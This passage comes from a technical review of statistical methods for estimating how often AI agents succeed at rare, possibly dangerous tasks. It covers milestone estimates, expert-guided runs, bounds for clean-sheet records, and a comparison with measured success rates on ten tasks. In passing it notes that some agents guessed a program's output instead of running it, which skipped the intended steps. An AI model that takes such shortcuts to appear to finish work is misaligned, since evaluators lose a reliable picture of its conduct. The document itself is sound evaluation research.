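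Leaving out failures also raises the estimate. Højmark and colleagues excluded failed guided runs from their averages because a probability of zero would equal infinitely many bits. At a step where 1% of options are acceptable, 85% of lists of 16 contain no acceptable option. Averaging over only the other 15% raises the mean estimate from 0.93% to 6.2%. In their experiments, the error from easy steps must have outweighed such effects, since the estimates were below the measured success rates on all ten tasks.

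### Adding trivial steps

Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can reliably convert expert bits alone into a success probability. Suppose an easy task has a high success rate and needs few expert bits, while a hard task has a low success rate and needs many. Trivial steps can be added to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world" after finding a bug. Each step adds at least one bit, because even the top-ranked output counts as one bit, but the agent almost never fails it. With enough of these steps, the two tasks have the same number of bits but very different success rates. A formula that takes only the bits as input must give both tasks the same probability, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

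The argument depends on each step adding a minimum number of bits. Højmark and colleagues expect that a different prior would reduce the problem but not entirely fix it. A prior that gives rank 1 a probability of 99% would add only 0.0145 bits for a trivial step, so 69 such steps would add one bit. But all the other ranks would share the remaining 1%, so choosing any of them would add at least 6.6 bits, even at a step where half the outputs work.

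Some algebra shows that this trade-off is unavoidable. Let cᵢ be the factor for rank i, whether or not it comes from a prior. With outputs in random order, the average factor at a step is

s × (c₁ + c₂(1−s) + c₃(1−s)² + …)

This equals s for every possible share only if the expression in brackets is always 1, which requires c₁ = 1 and all other factors to be zero. A run then counts only if the first output drawn makes progress at every step, which is direct counting with an expert as the grader. Factors based on rank alone therefore cannot use the lower-ranked outputs and remain unbiased at every level of difficulty.

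An evaluator could accept some bias and give rank 1 a factor of 1, keeping 1/(i(i+1)) for the other ranks. Trivial steps would then not lower the estimate. With 16 outputs in random order, the average factor would be too high by up to 44% at a hard step, and ten hard steps could inflate the estimate nearly 40-fold. For a safety evaluation, overestimating is at least more cautious than underestimating.

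Another rule gives an unbiased estimate of the probability's natural logarithm. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) applies it in cognitive science to estimate how likely a simulated person is to give the same response as a real participant. The simulation runs until a response matches the participant's. If the match comes at draw K, the estimate is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K−1)), or zero if K is 1.

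For an agent, this rule would assign a step 0 nats when the first output makes progress, 1 nat (1.44 bits) when the second does, and 1.5 nats when the third does. The average value is exactly −ln(s) at any level of difficulty, and the variance never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Adding "hello world" steps would no longer change the estimate.

The rule needs independent draws in random order, so the evaluator could not sort the outputs or drop duplicates. The expert would also have to keep reading until an output works, which takes 1/s outputs on average, or about a thousand when the share s is one in a thousand. The total charge from a single pass through ten hard steps could have a standard deviation of 4 nats, or a factor of nearly 60 in the probability. Averaging the charges over 16 passes would reduce this to a factor of about 3. The evaluator has to average the charges before converting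 to a probability, because converting each charge first would give 64% on average at a step where the share is 50%.

Mistakes that the agent can recover from still make the estimate too low. Suppose that at each of the extra steps the agent mistypes a command one time in ten, reads the error message and corrects it. If the expert rejects the mistyped command, each step counts as having a 90% chance of success. Ten such steps lower the estimate to 35% of what it was, although the agent finishes the task as often as before. The trivial-step argument therefore applies, in this weaker form, to any method that treats a rejected output as a failed run.

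### The expert's judgement and the method's reach

The number of expert bits depends on who chooses the outputs. If one expert accepts the top-ranked output and another accepts only the fourth, the factor changes from 1/2 to 1/20. Three such disagreements in one run change the estimate a thousandfold. An expert who knows the intended solution may reject an unusual approach that would have worked, while a less experienced one may accept an output that doesn't lead to a solution. Importance sampling would account for these differences through q(x), but the evaluator would then have to know how often a particular expert would choose each possible output.

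The conversion also gives a single estimate with no uncertainty interval. Højmark and colleagues repeated the guided run three times per task, which shows some of the scatter from the random outputs. Repetition doesn't reveal bias in the factors or in the expert's judgement, because that bias affects every run.

Expert best-of-N is much better at showing what an agent can do with guidance. It needs no milestones, so it works for tasks that the agent can solve in many different orders. It also produces behaviour that unaided runs would almost never show. If a task has ten steps and 10% of outputs at each step make progress, the unaided success rate is one in ten billion. With 16 outputs per step, the expert finds an acceptable output at a given step 81% of the time, and 13% of guided runs reach the goal.

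A guided run shows the evaluator which steps need help and starts the later steps from text the model wrote. These starting points may still be tidier than the states the agent reaches alone. Guided runs also take human labour, because the expert may have to read 160 outputs in a ten-step run.

### The Expert Completion Ratio

The researchers who tested expert best-of-N also proposed a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many of the N outputs make progress and continues from the best one. If three of ten do, the estimated share is 30%. The product of these shares estimates the end-to-end success rate, so the method treats each message as a small milestone.

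Duplicates stay in the list because they affect the share of correct outputs. If nine of ten outputs are the same correct command and the tenth is incorrect, dropping duplicates would leave one correct and one incorrect output, making the share 50% instead of 90%.

The upper limit comes from the same Bayesian calculation as for milestones, but the prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/50. If m of N outputs make progress, the posterior mean is (m + 0.02)/(N + 0.04). When all ten of ten outputs make progress, this gives 99.8%, whereas a uniform prior would give 11/12. Over twenty trivial steps, the uniform prior would reduce the overall estimate to about 18%, while the 1/50 prior reduces it to 96%.

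The method assumes that a rejected output never leads to success. If 30% of outputs make progress and the agent later recovers from one in five of the others, the true pass rate for the step is 44%, but the method estimates 30%. Over ten such steps, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 46. This error is likely to grow as agents get better at correcting their own mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the branch the expert chooses is typical of those that made progress. Suppose five of ten outputs make progress at the first step and the expert continues from the best one. If one of ten outputs then makes progress at the second step, the calculation assumes the same 10% rate for the other four branches. The best branch probably has better prospects than the rest, so this tends to make the estimate too high. This overestimate may partly offset the underestimate from ignoring recoveries,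 but the two errors need not be similar in size.

The assumption about branches would be unnecessary if the expert only marked the acceptable outputs and software continued from one of them, chosen uniformly at random. The proof for resampled states would then apply, with outputs in place of stage attempts. The product of the raw shares would be an unbiased estimate of the probability that an unaided run makes progress at every step and reaches the goal, provided that runs that stall count as zero.

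The estimate could still vary a lot. For ten steps with a 50% share each and ten outputs per step, the relative standard error of one guided run is 126%. For ten complete unaided runs, which use about as many outputs, the figure would be about 1,000%. Very hard steps remain a problem, because at a step with a 1% share, 90% of lists of ten would contain no acceptable output. In a first trial on the ten tasks, most of which the agents solved fairly often, the new method came closer to the measured success rates than expert best-of-N did.

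### Other measures of help

Other researchers have measured how much help agents need without converting it to a success rate. The simplest measure is a count. *CowPilot* (2025), a system in which a person and an agent navigate websites together, records how often the person intervenes and how many steps each of them takes. One intervention can cover many steps, so the two counts may suggest different amounts of help.

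Some kinds of help are weak evidence about an agent's autonomy. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes an autonomy score that falls when a user has to correct the agent's course, but not when the agent asks for information that only the user has. *MatHarness* (2026), on agents for materials science, separates help that people give once and then store in the system from help they must give in every run. This distinction also matters for dangerous capabilities. If the same advice gets the agent past an obstacle every time, a user can put it in the prompt once, so counting its bits in every run understates how capable the agent would be for that user.

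Another approach is to find the least help an agent needs to succeed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first works alone, then a user (a person or another AI agent) becomes more involved each round until the agent passes a chosen threshold. The paper reports no results for this method. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) formally defines a similar measure, the lowest guidance level at which the probability of at least one success in N attempts reaches a target. It uses the guidance to train agents, but an evaluator could report the same measure. This would rank tasks by the help they need but would not give the unaided success rate.

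Comparisons with and without hints show how large the effect of help can be:

- In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated task in which an agent arranges for lamps to be made, a hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them raised one agent's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. The 95% intervals, over five random seeds, were 0.0 to 2.6 and 7.4 to 11.2.
- In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), increasingly detailed human hints raised GPT-4o's average score on a set of hard workplace tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. Letting the agent learn from repeated attempts added only 0.04.
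- The 20 programming tasks chosen by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, take experts more than 1,000 minutes on average, and the best agent they tested passed 16.7% unaided. A human-written plan or guidance during the work helped the agents more than a chance to correct themselves using test results.

These gains don't determine the probability of success without the hint. An agent that never succeeds alone in testing but succeeds 80% of the time with help might have an unaided success rate of one in fifty or one in a million. Estimating the unaided rate from the aided one requires some method of relating them, and by the trivial-step argument, that method can't be a fixed formula.

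van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, fit the connection to data. They gave language models graded amounts of help on mathematics problems and expert-level academic questions, for instance by showing the first part of a worked solution or by masking a fraction of its words. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. The shape of the rise depended on the kind of help: it was steady as they unmasked more words, but showing the start of a solution had little effect until most of it was visible.

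They then fitted one S-shaped curve to small models' accuracy as a function of both model size and hint level, and used it to predict the accuracy of a larger model with no hint. In one series of models, a fit to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted the accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. That fit used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. A standard fit to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they tested, using hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

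This approach has two drawbacks for an agent that rarely succeeds. The fitted curve has a flat floor, so below a certain level of ability it predicts the same accuracy for every model and can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. The errors are also large for such an agent, since 4.3 percentage points is 43 times a success rate of 0.1%. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to help predict performance on long agent tasks too, but they tested only questions whose answers a program can check or a grader can mark.

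## Theory: what a record with no successes can certify

If an agent fails every attempt at every milestone, even from prepared states, the milestone estimate is zero and the evaluator can only state an upper limit. The limits discussed so far apply to a single run, but an agent in use can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what a clean sheet (a record with no successes) implies about a whole campaign of attempts. This depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

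### Reset and retention

Their model is a chain of k milestones, all necessary and in a fixed order. The agent has a budget of B stage attempts, and both successful and failed attempts count against it. Each attempt at milestone i succeeds with probability pᵢ.

Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the start, as when an operator wipes the sandbox after each failed run. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so a failure uses up only that attempt. For example, an agent that has opened an account and rented a server still has both after a failed installation. The budget counts stage attempts rather than complete runs, so under full reset a run that fails at the third milestone uses three attempts.

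Suppose every milestone has the same small success rate p. Under full reset, the agent needs k passes in a row. Such a streak could start at almost any of the B attempts and has probability p^k each time, so the chance of finishing is about B·p^k when B·p^k is small.

Under full retention, the agent finishes once it has passed any k of its B attempts. When B is much larger than k, there are about B^k/k! ways to choose k attempts, and the agent passes all the chosen ones with probability p^k. The chance of finishing is therefore about (Bp)^k/k! when Bp is small.

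If a task has four milestones and an agent makes 100 attempts, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success at each milestone, its chance of completing the task is one in ten billion under the first formula (full reset) and about four in a million under the second (full retention). Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

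### Counting completion windows

These approximations assume equal success rates and independent attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove an upper bound that needs neither assumption by counting the positions where the decisive passes could occur.

Under full reset, a successful campaign ends with k passes in a row. The last of them can come at attempt k, k + 1 and so on up to B, which makes B − k + 1 possible windows. The agent passes every milestone in a given window with probability at most p₁p₂…pₖ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

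P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…pₖ

Under full retention, the k passes can fall on any k of the B attempts. The number of windows is then the binomial coefficient C(B, k) = B!/(k!(B − k)!), and

P(completion within B attempts) ≤ C(B, k) × p₁p₂…pₖ

Many real tasks have checkpoints that save progress at only some milestones. The table compares three rules for a task with four milestones and a budget of 100 stage attempts.

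| What a failure erases | Possible windows | Largest product of stage rates that keeps the bound at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 97 | 1 in 9,700 |
| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | 4,753 | 1 in 475,000 |
| Nothing but the attempt | 3,921,225 | 1 in 392 million |

The bound requires that the chance of passing milestone i never exceed pᵢ, whatever has happened before. The attempts need not be independent, so the agent can use its memory, change its strategy or take advice from a user, as long as this never raises the chance above pᵢ.

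### The "Implement paper" record

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the bound to the DeepMind record for "Implement paper", which has ten failures at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

The evaluator first finds the stage success rates that are compatible with the record. Forty failures have probability (1−p₁)¹⁰(1−p₂)¹⁰(1−p₃)¹⁰(1−p₄)¹⁰, and the evaluator rejects any combination of rates that makes this less than 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four rates are equal. Solving (1−p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 8.8%, so the largest product is p⁴ = 6.0 in 100,000, or about one in 16,600.

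Under full reset, the risk over B attempts is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.0000602, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

The true limit is a little higher because the windows overlap. A streak can only start where the previous one has failed, and at these rates a failed streak uses about 1.1 attempts on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extended the certificate to 185 attempts with a computer-assisted proof. Their program divided the compatible stage rates into about 1.3 million boxes and bounded the risk in each. At 186 attempts, some compatible rates give a risk above 1%, so no better calculation could extend the certificate under the same rule.

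Under full retention, the same forty failures certify only ten attempts. At the worst rates compatible with the record, the chance of collecting four passes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The gap between full reset and full retention widens as the number of attempts grows. Over 100 attempts, the record limits the chance of completion to about 0.6% under full reset but is compatible with a 98% chance under full retention.

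An agent that controls its own server is probably closer to full retention, because files there survive a failed step. If so, ten attempts is the more relevant figure for self-proliferation.

The next table shows how the certified budget changes with the size of the record, for the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts certified, full reset | Attempts certified, full retention |
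|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

With four milestones, doubling the number of tests from ten to twenty multiplies the certified budget by 14 under full reset but by less than two under full retention. Full retention makes certification impractical for large campaigns. To limit the risk to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures across four milestones under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

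### Credible bounds and frequentist guarantees

The DeepMind researchers' limit for this record, less than one in 2,700, applies to a single run. It is also a different kind of statement from the limit given by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who do not compare the two.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains the difference between credible and confidence intervals for small tests of language models. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior and the data, whereas a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. People often misread confidence intervals as credible intervals.

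When the record has no successes, the frequentist guarantee limits the chance of wrongly certifying an agent. If the product of the stage rates is above 6 in 100,000, the chance of seeing forty failures, and so of wrongly certifying the agent, is at most 2.5%. This holds for every combination of stage rates and needs no prior. It does not mean that, after forty failures, the product has a 97.5% chance of being below 6 in 100,000.

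The DeepMind priors show how far apart these two claims can be. Uniform priors on four stage rates imply a 99% chance, before any test, that the product of the rates is above 6 in 100,000, which is the frequentist limit after forty failures on the stages. Those failures reduce the chance to about 17%. A limit that leaves only a 2.5% chance of a higher product is about one in 2,700, roughly six times the frequentist limit. For forty failures on the complete task, the two methods almost agree, with a Bayesian limit of 8.6% and a frequentist limit of 8.8%.

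The credible bound is the more cautious of the two here, but its priors are hard to defend. Under them, the probability that all forty attempts fail is only 1 in 14,641. An evaluator who turned to milestones because the agent had failed the whole task would hardly have thought forty failures so unlikely. Priors that put more weight on low success rates would give a lower credible bound.

The frequentist guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the number of tests and the rule for certifying before seeing any results. Under the rule used for "Implement paper", if the agent passes even one test, the evaluator certifies nothing and the outcome is "unresolved". *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also uses this status and explicitly distinguishes it from "safe".

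A more common way to calculate error bars is to take the observed success rate plus or minus about two standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this fails when there are no successes, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly suggests certainty.

### How much comes from the assumptions

If an agent failed all 40 complete runs, its end-to-end success rate would be at most 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. If it instead failed all ten attempts at each of four stages, the product of the stage rates would be at most 6 in 100,000 at the same confidence. Both calculations solve (1−p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 for p, but the milestone calculation then raises p to the fourth power, which makes its limit about 1,460 times lower.

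To reach that limit by direct counting, the evaluator would need about 61,000 complete runs, all of them failures. The milestone calculation avoids those runs by assuming that an agent must pass four separate obstacles and that passing one never makes the next easier than the tests suggest.

That assumption also makes it easy to produce very low limits. If the evaluator had divided the task into eight milestones and recorded five failures at each, the total would still be forty failures, but the limit on the product would be about one in 276 million. An agent that fails at eight neighbouring steps may well be failing for one reason, such as being unable to use a particular tool, in which case the extra milestones add little evidence.

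One counterexample is the hidden shared cause described earlier, which alone determines the outcome of every attempt. If it is present in a fraction r of campaigns, the true completion rate is r, not the product of the stage rates.

With four milestones and r = 8.8%, forty tests in fresh campaigns would have a 2.5% chance of all failing. The milestone calculation would give 0.006%, but the true success rate would be 8.8%, the same as the limit from forty failed complete runs. The example violates the cap because the chance of passing the second milestone rises from r to 1 once the agent passes the first.

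Less extreme dependence can also matter. Suppose the hidden cause is present in 5% of runs and raises each stage's success rate from 1% to 50%. The average stage success rate is then 3.45%, and forty fresh tests produce no successes about a quarter of the time. The probability that a complete run succeeds is about one in 320, which is 52 times the certified limit.

If nothing is known about how several events depend on each other, the probability that they all happen can be as high as the smallest of their individual probabilities. *R-BED* recommends using this limit, called the Fréchet bound, for safety controls unless there is evidence that they fail independently. If two controls fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, the probability that both fail could be as high as 0.1, compared with 0.02 if they fail independently.

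With milestones, the end-to-end success rate can be as high as the lowest stage rate. If that stage rate were above 8.8%, forty failures in forty attempts at that stage would have a probability below 2.5%. The upper limit on the end-to-end rate is therefore 8.8%, which is no tighter than the limit from forty failed complete runs.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, reached the same result for safety software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Some of these systems have redundant channels and fail only if every channel fails. Bishop and Povyakalo show that N failure-free tests of individual channels support the same bound as N failure-free tests of the whole system. This holds for any dependence between the channels and any division of the tests among them. A passed milestone corresponds to a failed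 channel here, because the dangerous outcome requires the agent to pass every milestone.

Evaluators could also include their doubts in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds for software that has passed all its tests, allowing for doubt about whether the tests were independent. A rough calculation suggests how much doubt would matter for the record with no successes. Suppose an evaluator is 95% confident in the cap and otherwise assumes a fully shared cause. Weighting the two limits by these probabilities gives 0.95 × 0.006% + 0.05 × 8.8%, or about 0.45%. That is 74 times the limit with full confidence in the cap, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt.

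### Success from prepared states as a cap

The certificate applies in deployment only if the measured stage rates also cap the agent's chances there, which is the transport assumption described earlier. The shared cause can break this assumption. It also fails if the agent learns from its attempts, or if the states it reaches by itself are easier to continue from than the prepared ones.

Small violations have large effects because they multiply across the stages. If each of the four stage rates is twice as high in deployment as in the tests, their product is 16 times as high, and the certified budget under full reset drops from 169 attempts to 13. If each rate is three times as high, the budget drops to five attempts, one more than the minimum needed to complete the task.

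The audit cannot test the assumption because it covers only prepared states. Starting later stages from states the agent reached itself would help, but there are none beyond the start of the task, because the agent has never passed the first milestone. Results from other tasks give some reason to doubt the assumption, since Højmark and colleagues found that milestone estimates were often below the measured success rates.

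Engineers who test reactor protection software face a similar problem under better conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo describe how the primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station was tested in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that its failure probability was no more than one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the simulated emergencies occur in the same proportions as real ones. Operators normally reset such a system after each reactor shutdown, so the software starts from the same state every time. An agent that carries files and a long conversation from one attempt to the next does not.

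An evaluator can sometimes adjust the bound when test conditions differ from real ones. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) provides a method for protection systems whose test cases occur in different proportions from real demands. A similar adjustment for an agent would require knowing which states it reaches in deployment and how often, which is hard to find out if the agent has never got past the first stage.

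### Dividing the tests among milestones

If the assumptions hold and the evaluator can run a fixed number of tests, dividing them equally among the milestones is a good default. When the stage rates are small, the limit on their product is roughly proportional to 1/(n₁n₂…nₖ), where nᵢ is the number of failures at milestone i. For a given total, this limit is lowest when all the nᵢ are equal. The table compares different plans with forty failures at four milestones.

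| Failures at the four milestones | Upper limit on the product, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.006% |
| 25, 5, 5, 5 | 0.017% |
| 20, 20, 0, 0 | 0.78% |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | 8.8% |

A moderately uneven plan raises the limit about threefold. Leaving milestones untested raises it far more, because the agent might pass an untested milestone every time. But if the stages can depend on one another in any way, all four plans give the same limit of 8.8%.

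Under full retention, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that equal division is the best plan for every budget, apart from rounding. Under full reset, the best plan only approaches equal division as the stage rates shrink and the budget grows. The difference can be slight even with three attempts. With two milestones and stage rates of 10%, the first milestone should then get 48.65% of the tests instead of 50%.

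Checkpoints can make some tests unnecessary. Suppose an agent must pass three milestones in a row without a failure to reach a checkpoint, and then pass one more milestone. If every stage rate is 1%, the first three milestones together take about a million attempts on average and the last one takes about 100. An agent with 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass the last milestone if it reaches the checkpoint, so nearly all the tests should go to the first three. If the agent has only 200 attempts, the last milestone should get about half as many tests as each of the others.

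Steps that are certain to succeed, such as scripted set-up, need no tests and can reduce the number needed elsewhere. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a six-step task under full reset in which the first step and the last two always succeed. To limit the risk to 1% over 100 attempts, the simple window count requires 78 failures at the three uncertain steps. Every restart uses up an attempt on the scripted first step before the agent reaches the uncertain steps, so a count that includes these attempts requires only 63.

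The method for reactor software in Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, can be carried over to tasks with several routes, and it allows any dependence between the steps. The evaluator adds up the failures at all the steps of each route, and the route with the smallest total determines the limit on the success rate. If an agent can finish either by step A alone or by steps B and C together, 1,000 failures at each step limit the success rate to 0.3% at 95% confidence. Moving tests to A, for 1,500 failures there and 750 at each of B and C, lowers the limit to 0.2% for the same total. For more complicated structures, Bishop and Povyakalo find the best division of tests by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The evaluator still has to list every route, because the limit doesn't cover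 an agent that finds an unlisted one.

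## Experiment: both methods against measured success rates

The limits in the previous section hold only if the agent can succeed only through the listed milestones, and failures from prepared states can't show whether that is true. On tasks that an agent solves fairly often, an evaluator can run the whole task many times and compare the share of successes with the estimates from milestones and expert help. Højmark and colleagues did this in 2024 for ten tasks.

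Højmark, fidgetsinner (a username) and colleagues first reported the results on 22 July 2024 in a forum post, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They followed it with the paper in September, which they last revised in October 2024 for a workshop. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, so the results are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. They still matter because they compare both DeepMind methods with measured success rates on the same tasks.

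### Tasks and grading

The tasks involve a command line, short Python programs, and problems in logic or arithmetic. The researchers picked tasks in which each subtask depends on the result of the one before, which favours the milestone method. They adapted four from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. In one of these, "Marathon pace", the agent calculates how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance from the Earth to the Moon. In "Scavenger hunt", the agent works through a series of folders, each containing a puzzle that points to the next. In "Double then double", the agent only has to submit 1, double it, submit the result and so on.

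For each task, the researchers collected:

- 100 complete runs
- 100 attempts at each milestone, with later stages starting from the agent's own passing states
- three expert-guided runs for expert best-of-N, and three for their own alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio

Software checked the submitted answers, and the researchers then graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading, which they call "idealized", counts a run as a success only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone, in order, and the right final answer. Outcome-based grading requires only the right final answer. Every strict success is also an outcome-based success, so the difference between the two rates is the share of runs that got the right final answer without meeting the milestone conditions.

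| Task (number of milestones) | Strict rate | Outcome-based rate | Milestone mean | Milestone 97.5% quantile | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script (2)* | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program (2)* | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Marathon pace (2)* | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% | below 0.05% | 8.2% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
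| Secret Santa (3) | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Scavenger hunt (5) | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Food sales (2) | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Fibonacci square (3) | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Freon volume (2) | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Double then double (8)* | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

\* GPT-3.5-turbo; the other tasks used GPT-4o.

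The milestone columns come from the Bayesian calculation with uniform priors, and the 97.5% quantile is its upper limit.

### The fit under strict grading

Strict grading enforces the assumption that a successful run passes every milestone in order, so milestone estimates should match the measured rates. For nine of the ten tasks, they match to within about one combined standard error. The milestone means are on average 1.8 percentage points below the strict rates, with a standard error of about 1.9 points.

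This is good evidence that sampling from the agent's own passing states works when the milestones capture every success. But it can't rule out moderate errors on single tasks, because the difference between the measured success rate, based on 100 runs, and the milestone estimate, based on 100 attempts per stage, typically has a standard error of about six percentage points.

The figures for "Double then double" don't fit the described method. With uniform priors, even a perfect record of 100 passes at each of eight milestones gives a mean of (101/102)⁸, or 92.4%, below the published 95.2%. The upper limit is also closer to the mean than 100 attempts per milestone would produce. This row probably comes from several hundred attempts per milestone. The discrepancy matters little because the agent almost always succeeds at this task.

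### The outlier

In "Agent script", the agent modifies a small program, runs it, and modifies it again based on the output. The milestone mean is 0.1% and the strict rate is 1%. Højmark and colleagues call this a significant outlier because even a 99.99% interval around the milestone estimate does not reach 1%.

The measured 1% rate comes from a single success in 100 runs, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.03% to 5.4% for the true rate. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, about 10% of such experiments would produce at least one success. The milestone estimate may be too low, but one success is weak evidence of that.

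The stage results give a better reason for doubt. Only seven of the 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and the researchers judged all seven solutions poor. The published mean and upper limit are consistent with none of 100 attempts passing the second stage. When the researchers reran that stage from a human-written golden solution, the overall estimate rose to 4.3%, which implies a second-stage success rate of about 55%.

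Changing the starting state raised the agent's success rate at the same milestone from almost zero to slightly above 50%. This looks like the small-pool problem in resampling. Suppose that one in ten of the agent's passing states is as good as the golden solution and that the rest never lead to success. A pool of seven would contain no good state 48% of the time, in which case the second stage would record no successes however many attempts the evaluator made. The true strict rate would be about 0.4%, and 100 complete runs would include at least one success about a third of the time. Resampling is unbiased over many repetitions of the whole procedure, but the researchers built only one pool per task.

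The researchers describe the 4.3% estimate as significantly higher than the true rate. That is also too strong, because a true rate of 4.3% would produce one success or none in about 7% of experiments with 100 runs. The two milestone estimates differ by a factor of about 40, but there are too few complete runs to clearly reject either. Early trials had already shown that golden solutions could push estimates up or down, but choosing between the two starting points on this task would take many more complete runs.

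### Successes that the milestones left out

Outcome-based grading is closer to what matters in practice, since someone who wants a dangerous task done rarely cares about the intermediate steps. With this grading, all ten milestone means are below the measured rates, by an average of 14 percentage points, and seven measured rates are above the milestone upper limit.

The effect is clearest in "Freon volume", a task that asks for quantities of a refrigerant under various conditions. The milestone estimate of 55.6% is close to the strict rate of 58%, so the stage measurements were accurate. But the agent gave the right final answer in 91 runs, 33 of which did not meet the milestone conditions. The milestone estimate therefore implies a failure rate of 44%, while the agent actually failed 9% of the time.

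Across all ten tasks, the agents gave the right final answer in 582 of 1,000 runs, but 121 of those successes (21%) failed strict grading, a large share for tasks chosen to be sequential. Both counts come from the same runs, so the comparison doesn't depend on any estimator.

The data table doesn't separate the reasons. Højmark and colleagues mention agents that guessed a long program's output without running it, which is a real shortcut. They also mention wrong syntax and forgotten submissions, so a better checker might close part of the gap.

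The count of seven misses does not account for sampling error in the measured rates, each of which comes from only 100 runs. The next table adds an exact 95% interval for each of those seven rates.

| Task | Outcome-based rate | 95% interval for the true rate | Milestone upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.4% to 84.0% | 75.3% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 16.9% to 34.7% | 23.2% |
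| Secret Santa | 48% | 37.9% to 58.2% | 39.8% |
| Agent script | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Food sales | 95% | 88.7% to 98.4% | 84.4% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 83.6% to 95.8% | 64.9% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 69.7% to 86.5% | 47.7% |

The misses on "Collatz sequence" and "Marathon pace" are within sampling error, since the milestone mean lies inside the interval for the measured rate in both cases. "Secret Santa" is less clear. Its milestone upper limit also falls inside the interval, but the two estimates are about 2.5 standard errors apart, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The other four misses are clear. For "Agent script", for example, a true rate at the upper limit of 0.3% would give three or more successes in 100 runs only about 0.4% of the time.

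Some misses would occur even if the milestone method had no bias. A 97.5% upper limit should fall below the true rate one time in 40. The measured rate also has error, and if that error is about as large as the milestone estimate's, the measured rate will exceed the limit about one time in twelve, or 0.8 times on average over ten tasks. Five well-supported misses are far more than that, so the conclusion that milestone limits are unreliable under outcome-based grading still holds, though it now rests on five failures in ten rather than seven.

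On every task except "Agent script", the measured rate is never much more than twice the milestone mean. A factor of two would hardly matter to an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent succeeds once in a hundred runs or once in a million. On "Agent script", the only task with a low success rate, the two differ by a factor of about 30.

### Expert best-of-N

The expert scores are below the outcome-based rates on all ten tasks, by an average of 55 percentage points. "Double then double" shows the effect of the one-bit minimum per step. The agent succeeds in 96% of its runs on this task, so the top-ranked output will nearly always be acceptable. Picking that output at each of eight steps still gives a score of only 2⁻⁸, or 1/256, which matches the published 0.4%.

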